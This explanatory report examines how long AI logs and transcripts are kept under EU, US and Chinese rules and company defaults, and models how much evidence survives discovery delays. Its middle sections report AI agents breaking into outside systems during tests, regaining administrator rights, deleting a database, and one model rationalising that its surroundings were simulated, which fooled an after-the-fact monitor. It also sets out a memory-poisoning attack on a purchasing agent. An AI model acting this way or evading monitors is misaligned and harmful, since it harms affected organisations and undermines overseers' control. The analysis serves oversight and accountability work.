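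The delays in the table are hard to generalise from because of the common trigger. Anthropic's three months and Google's two months mostly measure how long before late July each break-in happened. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder and OpenAI had not investigated the alert of 19 July, both delays would have been longer by an unknown amount. Averaging the five figures would wrongly treat them as independent observations. The sample also contains only cases that someone eventually found.

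### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic could review past test runs because it had kept the transcripts. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, contained break-ins, four of them against the same organisation.

Checking a sample is a poor way to find events this rare. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had roughly a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A company that kept only a random 1% of the transcripts to save storage would have the same chance of still having one. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published the size of the samples it checked.

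The first search still missed the January break-in. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly and there were too many to review by hand. The agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

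This is reassuring, but the search had limits. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a harmful act that left none. Anthropic designed the search after seeing all four incidents, so finding them again is weak evidence that it would catch something unfamiliar. In the second stage, a Claude model reviewed the work of other Claude models.

The transcripts can still be searched again. If Anthropic had treated July's search as complete and deleted the transcripts it had cleared or left out, the record of the January case would have been lost. Old transcripts are useful partly because people can later check them for things they did not think to look for the first time. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

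### Causes older than the harmful act

In the testing incidents, the transcript of a single run usually contained both the harmful act and the steps that led to it. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The slow attacks described earlier are different because the attacker plants false entries in the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent reads e-mails from suppliers and saves useful facts. In January an attacker posing as a supplier writes that it is changing banks. A second e-mail in February gives a new account number, and a third in March thanks the company for confirming it. None of them looks alarming, and the agent saves a note each time. In September it pays a large invoice into the attacker's account. The company discovers the fraud in November, when the real supplier asks about its money.

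The discovery delay is two months, well within a six-month retention period. The company can see from its log that the agent consulted its notes and then made the payment, and it still has the notes. But the log entries showing where the notes came from expired between July and September, so the company can't tell whether an outsider, an employee or another agent supplied the false account number. It also can't easily learn what else the same sender told the agent.

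Pustozerova and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they warned about the AI Act's six-month minimum. Drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, they recommend recording every time an agent's memory is read or written, and the origin of any outside material the agent used. If an agent can change its own memory, investigators need a full copy or a version history, protected against tampering. In the invented case, investigators could have traced the three e-mails with only a short note of the source, stored with each memory entry for as long as the entry existed.

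The warning is based more on how agents work than on recorded cases. The same paper notes that researchers have documented relatively few real attacks designed specifically for AI systems, because criminals mostly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. It also describes the period that logs need to cover before and after an incident as unresolved. Nobody has the data to say whether six months is ample for most memory attacks or far too short. The AI Act's rules on serious incidents don't require reporting of a compromise that has not yet caused serious harm, so official figures may be slow to settle the question.

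A similar incident occurred at OpenAI over a few days, without any outside attacker. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on a shared server and used it to regain administrator rights. A log of only the later agents' run would have recorded their use of the material but not how it got there.

The cause can also lie in a model's training. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from millions of past training and test runs and found that models had increasingly learned to probe systems they were not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A company that kept only the transcripts of the break-in could not have traced the behavior back to training.

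Anthropic used an old copy of Claude Mythos 5 to help investigate the model's training. Before the release, the company had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, a choice the company now considers a mistake.

The company's researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of such exercises. They then scored both this copy and the released model from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify carrying on. The median score was 2 for the retrained copy and 4 for the released model. The test used only 12 invented scenarios, and the company says it has not found a single root cause. It could make this comparison only because it had kept the earlier copy.

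### Live monitoring instead of long storage

If a monitor stops a harmful act before it happens, nobody needs the transcript months later. Some evidence from 2026 supports relying on live monitoring. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. After the July discoveries, Anthropic built a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the agent seems to be trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

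Anthropic also tried two monitors it had built for other purposes. One, called auto mode, checks actions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The other scans transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the after-the-fact monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
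| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about half the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

The after-the-fact monitor did worst on the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted on that basis. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. For the internal research model, including the reasoning helped the monitor, because the actions alone did not make the harm clear. An organisation that stored only the reasoning or only the actions would have had trouble detecting the harm in one of these cases.

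These results favour live blocking over checking transcripts afterwards, but old transcripts are still needed. Anthropic tested the monitors on transcripts it had kept, and without them it could not have found the weakness in the after-the-fact monitor or shown that the new ones worked. Because it built the new monitors with these incidents in mind, their success is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. Casar objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others test their own monitors on that case.

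Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's alert of 27 June worked, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which should help when someone sees the alert.

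Monitors can also be switched off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in monitoring that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors were using Claude through platforms for collecting human feedback. A setting intended only for internal use turned off the filters on those platforms and stopped them from recording suspicious conversations. The only way to find out whether anyone had misused the models was to go back to the raw transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months and noticed the gap in April 2026, it could not have checked the first five months of conversations.

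## How long records must be kept and are kept today

The EU's AI Act would not have required Anthropic to keep the transcript that revealed its January break-in. The Act's rules on keeping logs cover only high-risk systems, and they don't yet apply to anyone. The Act also doesn't cover a company's testing of a model before release, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Anthropic still had the transcript because it had chosen to keep it. In Europe and the United States, company settings also determine how long most chatbot conversations are kept.

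### What the AI Act requires

The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. High-risk purposes include scoring people's creditworthiness, assessing who may receive public benefits and selecting job applicants. Social media feeds and general-purpose agents are usually not classed as high-risk. Some of the simpler software that has harmed people, such as Robodebt, would not be either, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and Robodebt only divided a year's income by 26.

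The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to detecting risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

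A bank has no such list to follow, so it could argue that recording the time, the score and the model version is enough. An investigator would then lack the applicant's original answers, as the analyst at the invented bank did.

Article 19, as reproduced by activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs "for a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the rule for deployers in nearly the same words. Six months is therefore not always enough. If people normally have two years to challenge a decision, a regulator could reasonably decide that the appropriate period is at least two years. But the Act doesn't set out a method for working out the period, and an organisation that wants to delete early will probably treat the minimum as the rule. The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify how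 deployers should work out the period.

Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. Suppose a benefits office rents a scoring tool, and the tool's maker sends part of each application to another company's language model. The office and the maker must keep their own logs. The model company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the scoring tool, so Articles 19 and 26(6) don't require it to keep any logs. The Act requires the tool's maker and the model company to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. The maker would have to ask for the logs in that agreement.

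The six months also give way to other laws that set a different period, particularly data protection law and, for banks, financial-services law.

Under the Act, a benefits office must keep logs for at least six months, the same minimum as a private company. Some summaries say that public authorities must keep them for at least a year, but paragraph 6 of the law's text, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, contains no such rule. National archive law may require much longer, such as the 12 years that the Dutch benefits office overlooked.

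Technical documentation must be kept far longer. activemind.legal's *Article 18* lists what a provider must keep available to the authorities for ten years: the technical documentation, papers on its quality controls, any changes and decisions by outside assessors, and its declaration that the system complies with the law. The list does not include working copies of old versions of the system, so an investigator in 2035 might be able to read how a 2028 model worked but have no way to run it.

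Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market, so the period can end while people are still using the system. If a provider sells a tool to a probation service in March 2028 and the service uses it until 2040, the provider could discard the documentation in March 2038.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change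 how long records must be kept.

An employer that starts keeping its hiring tool's logs on 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's requirement takes effect, could delete the earliest ones six months later, on 2 June 2028. Before the requirement takes effect, a company that deletes its scoring system's logs after a week does not break the Act, though it may break other laws.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a company puts a system into use before the starting date, the Act applies only once the company significantly changes the design. Further copies of the unchanged system are also exempt. A bank could start using a scoring model in November 2027 and never come under the log rules if it didn't significantly change the design. It's unclear whether retraining a model on newer data would count as a significant change. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August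 2030 to comply, even if the design stays the same.

The Commission can also relax the logging and documentation rules for AI in some products if other EU law gives people at least equal protection. It has to specify those systems by August 2027.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems, five years to impose a fine. Those systems include ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the breach continues, the five years start only when it stops. A company could face a fine in 2032 for something its system did in 2028, even though the log of that event might have been lawfully deleted in 2028. Similarly, US lenders must keep files for 25 months, but applicants have five years to sue.

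### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A language model that can do many tasks isn't high-risk in itself, so the log rules don't cover it. Its provider has separate duties under the Act. Most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have promised to meet those duties by following the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

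Companies that signed the whole Code must keep old versions of each model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. The makers of the most capable models must also keep descriptions of each model's design, safety tests and safeguards for at least ten years. They must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date they documented it, whichever is later.

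These records would help someone tracing a fault to a change in training, as OpenAI had to do when GPT-4o became excessively flattering. The Code doesn't set a period for users' conversations or for the full transcripts of tests. A company could keep a ten-page description of a security test for ten years but delete the transcript of the break-in after a month. The five-year period for incidents helps only once the company has recognised that an incident took place. According to the Omnibus, following the Code also does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

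### The upper limit in privacy law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. This principle is called storage limitation. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period, so each organisation has to choose one, tell people what it is or how it will decide, and be able to justify it.

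The EU's Court of Justice applied the principle to credit records in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, copied entries from a public register of people whom a court had released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The register deleted each entry after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. The court ruled that SCHUFA could not keep the entries longer than the register did. The entries might still have helped lenders predict who would repay, but that benefit did not outweigh the harm to people trying to start again.

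France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep logs of activity on their computer systems for six months to a year, or longer if they can show a need. One year is only twice the AI Act's six-month minimum.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so an organisation has to obey both. For the first six months there is little conflict, because the GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data that another law obliges it to keep. After that, the organisation needs its own reason, and it must be more specific than that the data might be useful one day. Defending itself against claims that people can still bring and handling appeals are both recognised reasons. Checking a scoring model for discrimination can also be one, if the organisation can explain which data the check requires and for how long.

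The reason for keeping a record has to fit the kind of record. The invented bank could delete the full log of an application after six months, because it contains everything the applicant typed, and keep the short decision record for five years in case the applicant sues. It could keep its monthly totals of approvals and refusals indefinitely if nobody could identify a person from them, since the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. Records with names replaced by numbers aren't anonymous while the bank can still match the numbers to people. People disagree about whether storage limitation should be relaxed when a harm surfaces late.

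Under the Omnibus, companies and agencies may now use sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in their systems if no other data would do. The Omnibus also sets a stricter upper limit on how long they may keep this information. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Permission to use such data could have helped the Dutch student finance agency, which had no data on ethnicity. But an agency that deletes the data after correcting a bias can't use it later to check whether the correction worked or to find the people it had treated unfairly.

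### State rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on how long companies must keep AI records, but some states have set rules for some of them. Since October 2025, California's rules on employment discrimination have required employers to keep job applications, other personnel records and data from automated decision systems for four years. That data includes what went into a decision and the result. Employers previously had to keep personnel records for two years. An employer that learns of a complaint must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

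The four-year retention period fits the deadlines for complaints quite well. A rejected applicant generally has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, then one year to sue after the department tells her she may. An investigation in between can take the case past four years, but by then the employer will usually know about the complaint and have a duty to save the records.

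The duty to keep records falls on the employer, which may not have the data. The law firm Jones Walker warns that a software vendor's terms can leave a customer unable to retrieve prompts, outputs or logs. An employer that rents a hiring tool would need to arrange access before the vendor deletes any of them.

State laws on the most advanced models mainly cover companies' safety documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the redacted information for five years. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that went further, requiring developers to keep test results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The governor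 signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law.

State rules may also be overturned. In January 2026 the Department of Justice memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. California's employment rules may be harder to challenge than its law on advanced models, because they are part of a much older body of discrimination law.

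### The Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) describes it as guidance on evaluating these companies' compliance programmes, which are their internal systems for preventing and detecting crime. Prosecutors consider those programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle.

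*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings and of what the AI system did. Prosecutors can ask whether independent staff could retrace an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

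The memorandum also mentions zero data retention, under which a model provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should consider whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, e-mails the supplier and places the order overnight. If the company had kept its own record of the agent's instructions and actions, it could probably defend that choice. If neither the company nor the model provider had kept anything, only the supplier's e-mails and the order would remain.

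Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the department's memorandum as creating "no new legal obligations" and requiring no particular method of record-keeping. The memorandum therefore sets no retention period. Keeping poor records is not itself a crime, and a prosecutor still has to prove every element of an offence. But a company that can't show what its AI agent did will find it harder to argue that it controlled the agent. The department also says that detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can count strongly in a company's favour, which gives companies a practical reason to keep records for longer than the law requires.

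It's too early to know how much difference this will make. The department may revise the guidance, and no prosecutor has yet had time to apply it in a published case. Robinson also notes that it is unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with a privacy law. A company operating in Europe could have reason to delete records under the GDPR and reason to keep the same records under the memorandum.

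### Records of US government agencies

Federal agencies have their own rules, which can allow early deletion. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), whether a prompt or an answer becomes a federal record depends on what officials do with it, such as relying on it for a decision or sending it to others. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

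Even material that counts as a record may not be kept long. Agencies can delete records only under an approved schedule, but the National Archives identifies existing schedules that let them destroy "transitory" records when they no longer need them and "intermediary" records as soon as they have created the next record. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to draft a letter refusing a disability claim and then edits the draft. If the draft counts as an intermediary record, she could delete it once the letter is finished. The claimant's lawyer would then have the letter but couldn't tell whether the official or the chatbot had first proposed the refusal.

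Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their use of AI in effect shield their decisions from oversight. The Dutch probation cases support this argument, since nobody had recorded the officers' views before the officers saw OxRec's score. Saving every prompt would still be burdensome for an agency whose staff use chatbots to tidy up e-mails. A narrower rule could cover only prompts and answers that contribute to a decision about a particular person.

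### China's six-month rules

China also has a six-month minimum, but its rule has been in force much longer and covers far more companies. Since June 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep logs of network activity and security events for at least that long. Network operators include almost any organisation that runs an online service, AI companies among them. The law is mainly about security, so companies can comply without logging the information needed to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

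A second rule has required services in China to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video since September 2025. A service may give a user a version without the visible label if the user asks for it and the service first explains the user's own duty to label the material. The service must then keep a record for at least six months of who received that version. The record would help the police trace a fake video that caused trouble within weeks, but the service may have deleted the record if the video resurfaced a year later.

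### What AI companies keep by default

Where the law sets no retention period, AI companies choose their own and can change it at short notice. Until August 2025, Anthropic normally removed consumers' conversations from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting them. It then announced that it would keep conversations for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and kept the old period for everyone else.

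Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, ChatGPT kept a conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then normally removed it within 30 days. Google's Gemini app deleted conversations after 18 months unless the user chose a different setting. If human reviewers had read a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separated from the user's account. Users therefore largely controlled how long their records lasted, and someone who had deleted an upsetting exchange could find two months later that neither she nor the company had a copy.

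Businesses usually use AI models through an interface that lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted these prompts and answers within 30 days, and Google kept those from its Gemini interface for 55 days to detect abuse. A business can keep its own copy for as long as the law allows, so the short default does the most damage when the business assumes the model provider is keeping the records.

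Companies keep material for longer if their filters flag it as a possible breach of the rules. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep flagged prompts and answers for two years, and the scores its filters gave them for seven. After two years, an investigator could still see that a conversation had been flagged, but could no longer read it. This longer period applies only to material the filters flag. Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors' 133 million chats, so they could not flag any of them.

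Under zero data retention, the provider normally doesn't keep even 30 days of traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic offered it to approved business customers in 2025, with exceptions for legal duties and suspected misuse. Some functions didn't work with zero data retention. For example, if a customer let Google's models use Google Search, Google stored the prompts and answers for 30 days, and the customer could not turn this off.

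A court can order a company to keep data it would normally delete, but only if the data still exist. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order lasted until late September. It did not cover business customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

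### What cloud services keep by default

Many organisations run their AI systems on a cloud service, which keeps an audit log of who changed or used what. Amazon's cloud shows customers the last 90 days of administrative activity, and Microsoft's Azure keeps its activity log for 90 days. Google's cloud keeps two logs, one of administrative changes for 400 days and one of who read or changed data, for 30 days. For most Google services, customers have to turn the second log on. Customers of all three companies can pay to store copies for longer.

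Microsoft keeps the standard audit log for its office software, which includes use of the Copilot assistant, for 180 days. The AI Act's minimum is six months, so a deployer that relied on this setting would fall one to four days short, depending on the months covered.

These logs also generally don't contain the conversation, so keeping them for a long time can give a false sense of security. An audit log might show when an employee's account called a language model, but not what the employee asked or what the model replied. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, records prompts and answers only if the customer turns this on. If nobody has done so before the harm occurs, storing the logs for ten years won't recover the missing text.

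The defaults in the table are those that the companies published in 2025.

| Type of rule | Record | Who keeps it | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | 6 months or longer if appropriate; applies from December 2027 at the earliest | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| Legal minimum | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Provider | 10 years from release; same starting dates | AI Act, Article 18 |
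| Legal minimum | Data from automated employment decisions | Employer in California | 4 years | California's employment discrimination rules |
| Legal minimum | Details blacked out of published safety documents | Large AI developer | 5 years | California's frontier AI law |
| Legal minimum | Consumer loan applications | US lender | 25 months | Regulation B |
| Legal minimum | Network logs | Network operator in China | 6 months | Cybersecurity Law |
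| Legal minimum | Who received AI content without a visible label | AI service in China | 6 months | China's labelling rules |
| Voluntary minimum | Documentation of general-purpose models | Companies that signed | 10 years from release | Code of Practice |
| Voluntary minimum | Information about serious incidents | Companies that signed | 5 years | Code of Practice |
| Legal maximum | Anything that identifies a person | Any organisation under the GDPR | As long as the purpose requires | GDPR, Article 5 |
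| Legal maximum | Sensitive data for detecting bias | Provider or deployer | Until the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | AI Act, Article 4a |
| Default | Consumer chats | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Company terms |
| Default | Consumer chats | Anthropic | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Company terms |
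| Default | Consumer chats | Google | 18 months | Company terms |
| Default | Business interface traffic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Company terms |
| Default | Business interface traffic | Google | 55 days | Company terms |
| Default | Flagged prompts and answers | Anthropic | Up to 2 years; filter scores up to 7 | Company terms |
| Default | Administrative activity | Amazon and Microsoft clouds | 90 days | Product documentation |
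| Default | Administrative activity | Google's cloud | 400 days | Product documentation |
| Default | Use of office software, including Copilot | Microsoft | 180 days | Product documentation |

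## How much evidence is left when a harm is discovered

The delays described so far range from a day to about 11 years, and the retention periods from 30 days to ten years or more. Two formulas combine these figures. The first gives the chance that the record of a single harmful act still exists when someone discovers the harm. The second gives the share of records that survive when a fault has been harming people for years.

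### One-off harms

Suppose an organisation deletes every record after a retention period R. One of its AI agents does something harmful, and someone discovers it after a delay D. The record still exists if D is no longer than R. Nobody knows D in advance, so the most anyone can give is a probability:

chance that the record survives = chance that D ≤ R

If people discover 70% of harms from AI systems within six months, an organisation that keeps records for six months will still have the relevant record in 70% of cases.

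The average delay before discovery isn't enough to work out how often records will still exist when a harm is discovered. If nine out of ten incidents take a month to discover and one takes 51 months, the average is six months, and keeping records for six months would cover nine of the ten. If all ten took seven months, the average would be only a month longer, but six months of records would cover none of them.

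When the cause is older than the harm, the delay has to be measured from the cause. The company needed ten months of records, rather than two, to trace the first false e-mail to the invented purchasing agent.

### Continuing harms

Now suppose that a faulty system makes v decisions a year at a steady rate, and that someone discovers the fault after D years. By then it has made v × D decisions. The organisation still has the records from the last R years, which cover v × R of them. Dividing the second number by the first gives the surviving share:

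surviving share = (v × R) ÷ (v × D) = R ÷ D

If R is longer than D, every record still exists, so the share is never more than 1.

Dutch probation officers used OxRec about 44,000 times a year for about seven years, or some 308,000 times in total, before inspectors found the swapped formulas. Six months of records would cover about 22,000 of those uses (7%), and 25 months would cover about 92,000 (30%). Both periods are hypothetical, since the AI Act's six-month minimum did not apply to OxRec and the 25-month rule is for American lenders.

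With 22,000 records, an inspector could easily prove the fault by calculating one prisoner's risk by hand from their answers and the published formula, then comparing it with the software's result. But there would be no record of the other 286,000 uses, including every one from 2018 to 2024. If she had the software's version history, she could prove that it had been wrong since 2018, but she still could not name anyone it had wrongly scored before 2025.

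The number of surviving records, v × R, does not depend on how long the fault lasted. A busy system therefore holds enough recent records to prove most faults, however late someone looks, but a small system may not. The hypothetical lender with 200 applications a month never has enough files to detect a three-point gap reliably, so it could fail to find the fault or identify the first people harmed.

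The formula also assumes steady use. If use doubles every year and someone finds the fault after three years, six months of records will cover about a third of all the decisions, instead of the sixth they would cover with steady use. The earliest victims' records are still gone, although those victims are a smaller share of the total.

A bigger problem arises if the organisation replaced the faulty system before anyone noticed the fault. A bank that keeps files for 25 months has no records left from a model it retired three years ago. Its remaining files come from a different model, so they can't show what was wrong with the old one.

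Records also continue to be deleted after a harm is discovered unless someone orders a halt. The probation service received the provisional findings on OxRec seven months before the public found out. Under a six-month retention rule with no legal hold, every OxRec record on file when the service received those findings would have been deleted before the public found out.

An investigator who needs two kinds of record about the same decision is limited by whichever kind is kept for less time. The invented bank took 39 months to find its faulty rule. Its decision records, kept for five years, still cover every affected applicant, but its logs, kept for six months, cover only about 15% of them.

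### Fifteen cases and five retention periods

The table below applies five retention periods to the cases with usable dates. "Yes" means a record of the first harmful event would still have existed on the day the harm was discovered. Thirty days is a common default for business use of AI models, and six months is the AI Act's minimum for logs. US lenders must keep consumer applications for 25 months, Australian employers must keep pay records for seven years, and the AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years. The table applies every period to every case, regardless of which rules covered the organisation or what it actually kept.

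| Case | Discovery delay | 30 days | 6 months | 25 months | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database | About a day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equifax's wrong credit scores | 2 weeks at most | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | About 4 weeks | Yes, just | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
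| Gemini enters three companies' systems | About 2 months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | About 3 months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook's fault in demoting posts | About 5 months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | More than 6 months | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Up to 15 months | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
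| Michigan's MiDAS | About 2 years | No | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Equifax's duplicated debts | Just over 2 years, or more | No | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | About 4 years | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robodebt | More than 4 years | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OxRec | About 7 years | No | No | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Dutch student grant checks | Up to 11 years | No | No | No | No | Probably not |

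Several of these delays depend on which dates are used. The delay for the childcare benefit model is measured from its launch in 2013 to the ombudsman's report in August 2017. It would be about seven years if measured to the data protection authority's finding of discrimination in July 2020. Robodebt's delay would be zero if the government lawyers' first warning counted as discovery. Facebook's fault in demoting posts may have gone unnoticed for more than two years. Earnest's student loan model is left out because it has no public starting date.

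Six months of records would have covered the first event in seven of the 15 cases, and 25 months in nine or ten. The cases are not a random sample, and the same event brought to light the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models, so these counts don't show that 25 months is enough for about two-thirds of all harms.

A "No" is also less final for continuing harms than for one-off ones, because records of the later cases may survive. The Dutch student finance agency would have lost the first students' files under any of the five rules. But if it checked students at a steady rate, keeping records for even six months would have left it with about 5% of all the files.

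All the harms caused by AI agents surfaced within months, while most of the faults in decisions about people took years to surface. Every agent case in the table happened in 2025 or 2026, so none could have shown a delay of seven years, though harms caused by agents may also surface sooner.

### Harms nobody has discovered yet

The table also leaves out every harm that is still hidden. This causes a bias called right truncation, and a worked example shows how large it can be.

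Suppose that organisations deployed 600 faulty systems at an even rate over the past six years, and that each began to do harm on its first day. The true discovery delay averages five years and follows an exponential distribution, so a hidden harm has the same chance of surfacing each month, however long it has been hidden. The table shows what a researcher would find today.

| Deployed | Faulty systems | Discovered so far | Average delay of those discovered |
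|---|---|---|---|
| In the past year | 100 | 9 | 0.3 years |
| 1 to 2 years ago | 100 | 26 | 0.7 years |
| 2 to 3 years ago | 100 | 39 | 1.2 years |
| 3 to 4 years ago | 100 | 50 | 1.6 years |
| 4 to 5 years ago | 100 | 59 | 1.9 years |
| 5 to 6 years ago | 100 | 67 | 2.3 years |
| All | 600 | About 250 | 1.6 years |

The overall share comes from a formula in which m is the average delay and T is the number of years since the first deployment:

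share discovered = 1 − (m ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T ÷ m))

With m = 5 and T = 6, the share of harms the researcher sees is 1 − 0.833 × 0.699, or 42%. The researcher sees 250 harms, with an average delay of 1.6 years, and misses the other 350. Looking only at the oldest systems brings the average delay slightly closer to the true average, but it is still less than half of it.

About 84% of the known harms surfaced within three years, but the figure falls to 45% when harms still to be discovered are counted. An organisation that used only the known harms to set a retention period would therefore greatly overestimate how safe it is to keep records for just three years.

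Rapid growth makes the bias worse because more of the systems are new. If deployments had doubled every year instead of staying level, only about 22% of the harms would have surfaced by now, and the average delay among those would be about one year.

### Corrections from epidemiology and insurance

Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak. They usually learn of an infection only when the patient falls ill, so people with long incubation periods are missing from the early data. Undiscovered harms are missing from the data on AI systems in the same way. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such missing cases from censoring, in which researchers know that an event happened but not exactly when. The starting date for OxRec is censored, since the errors date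 from some point in 2018.

To correct for truncation, a statistician estimates how likely each harm was to surface in the time available. In the example, a harm that began two years ago had a 33% chance of surfacing by now, so each one that has surfaced represents about three that began then. But the 33% depends on the true average delay, which she doesn't know yet, so she tries many possible averages and picks the one that best fits the delays she can see.

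This works only with a lot of data. Even if the statistician had all 250 discovered harms and knew that the delays followed an exponential distribution, she could place the true average only between roughly three and 11 years. With 15 cases, the number in the table above, an average of less than two years and an average of several decades would both fit. The estimates are so imprecise because she sees only the first six years of the pattern, and over that period delays that average five years look much like delays that average 20.

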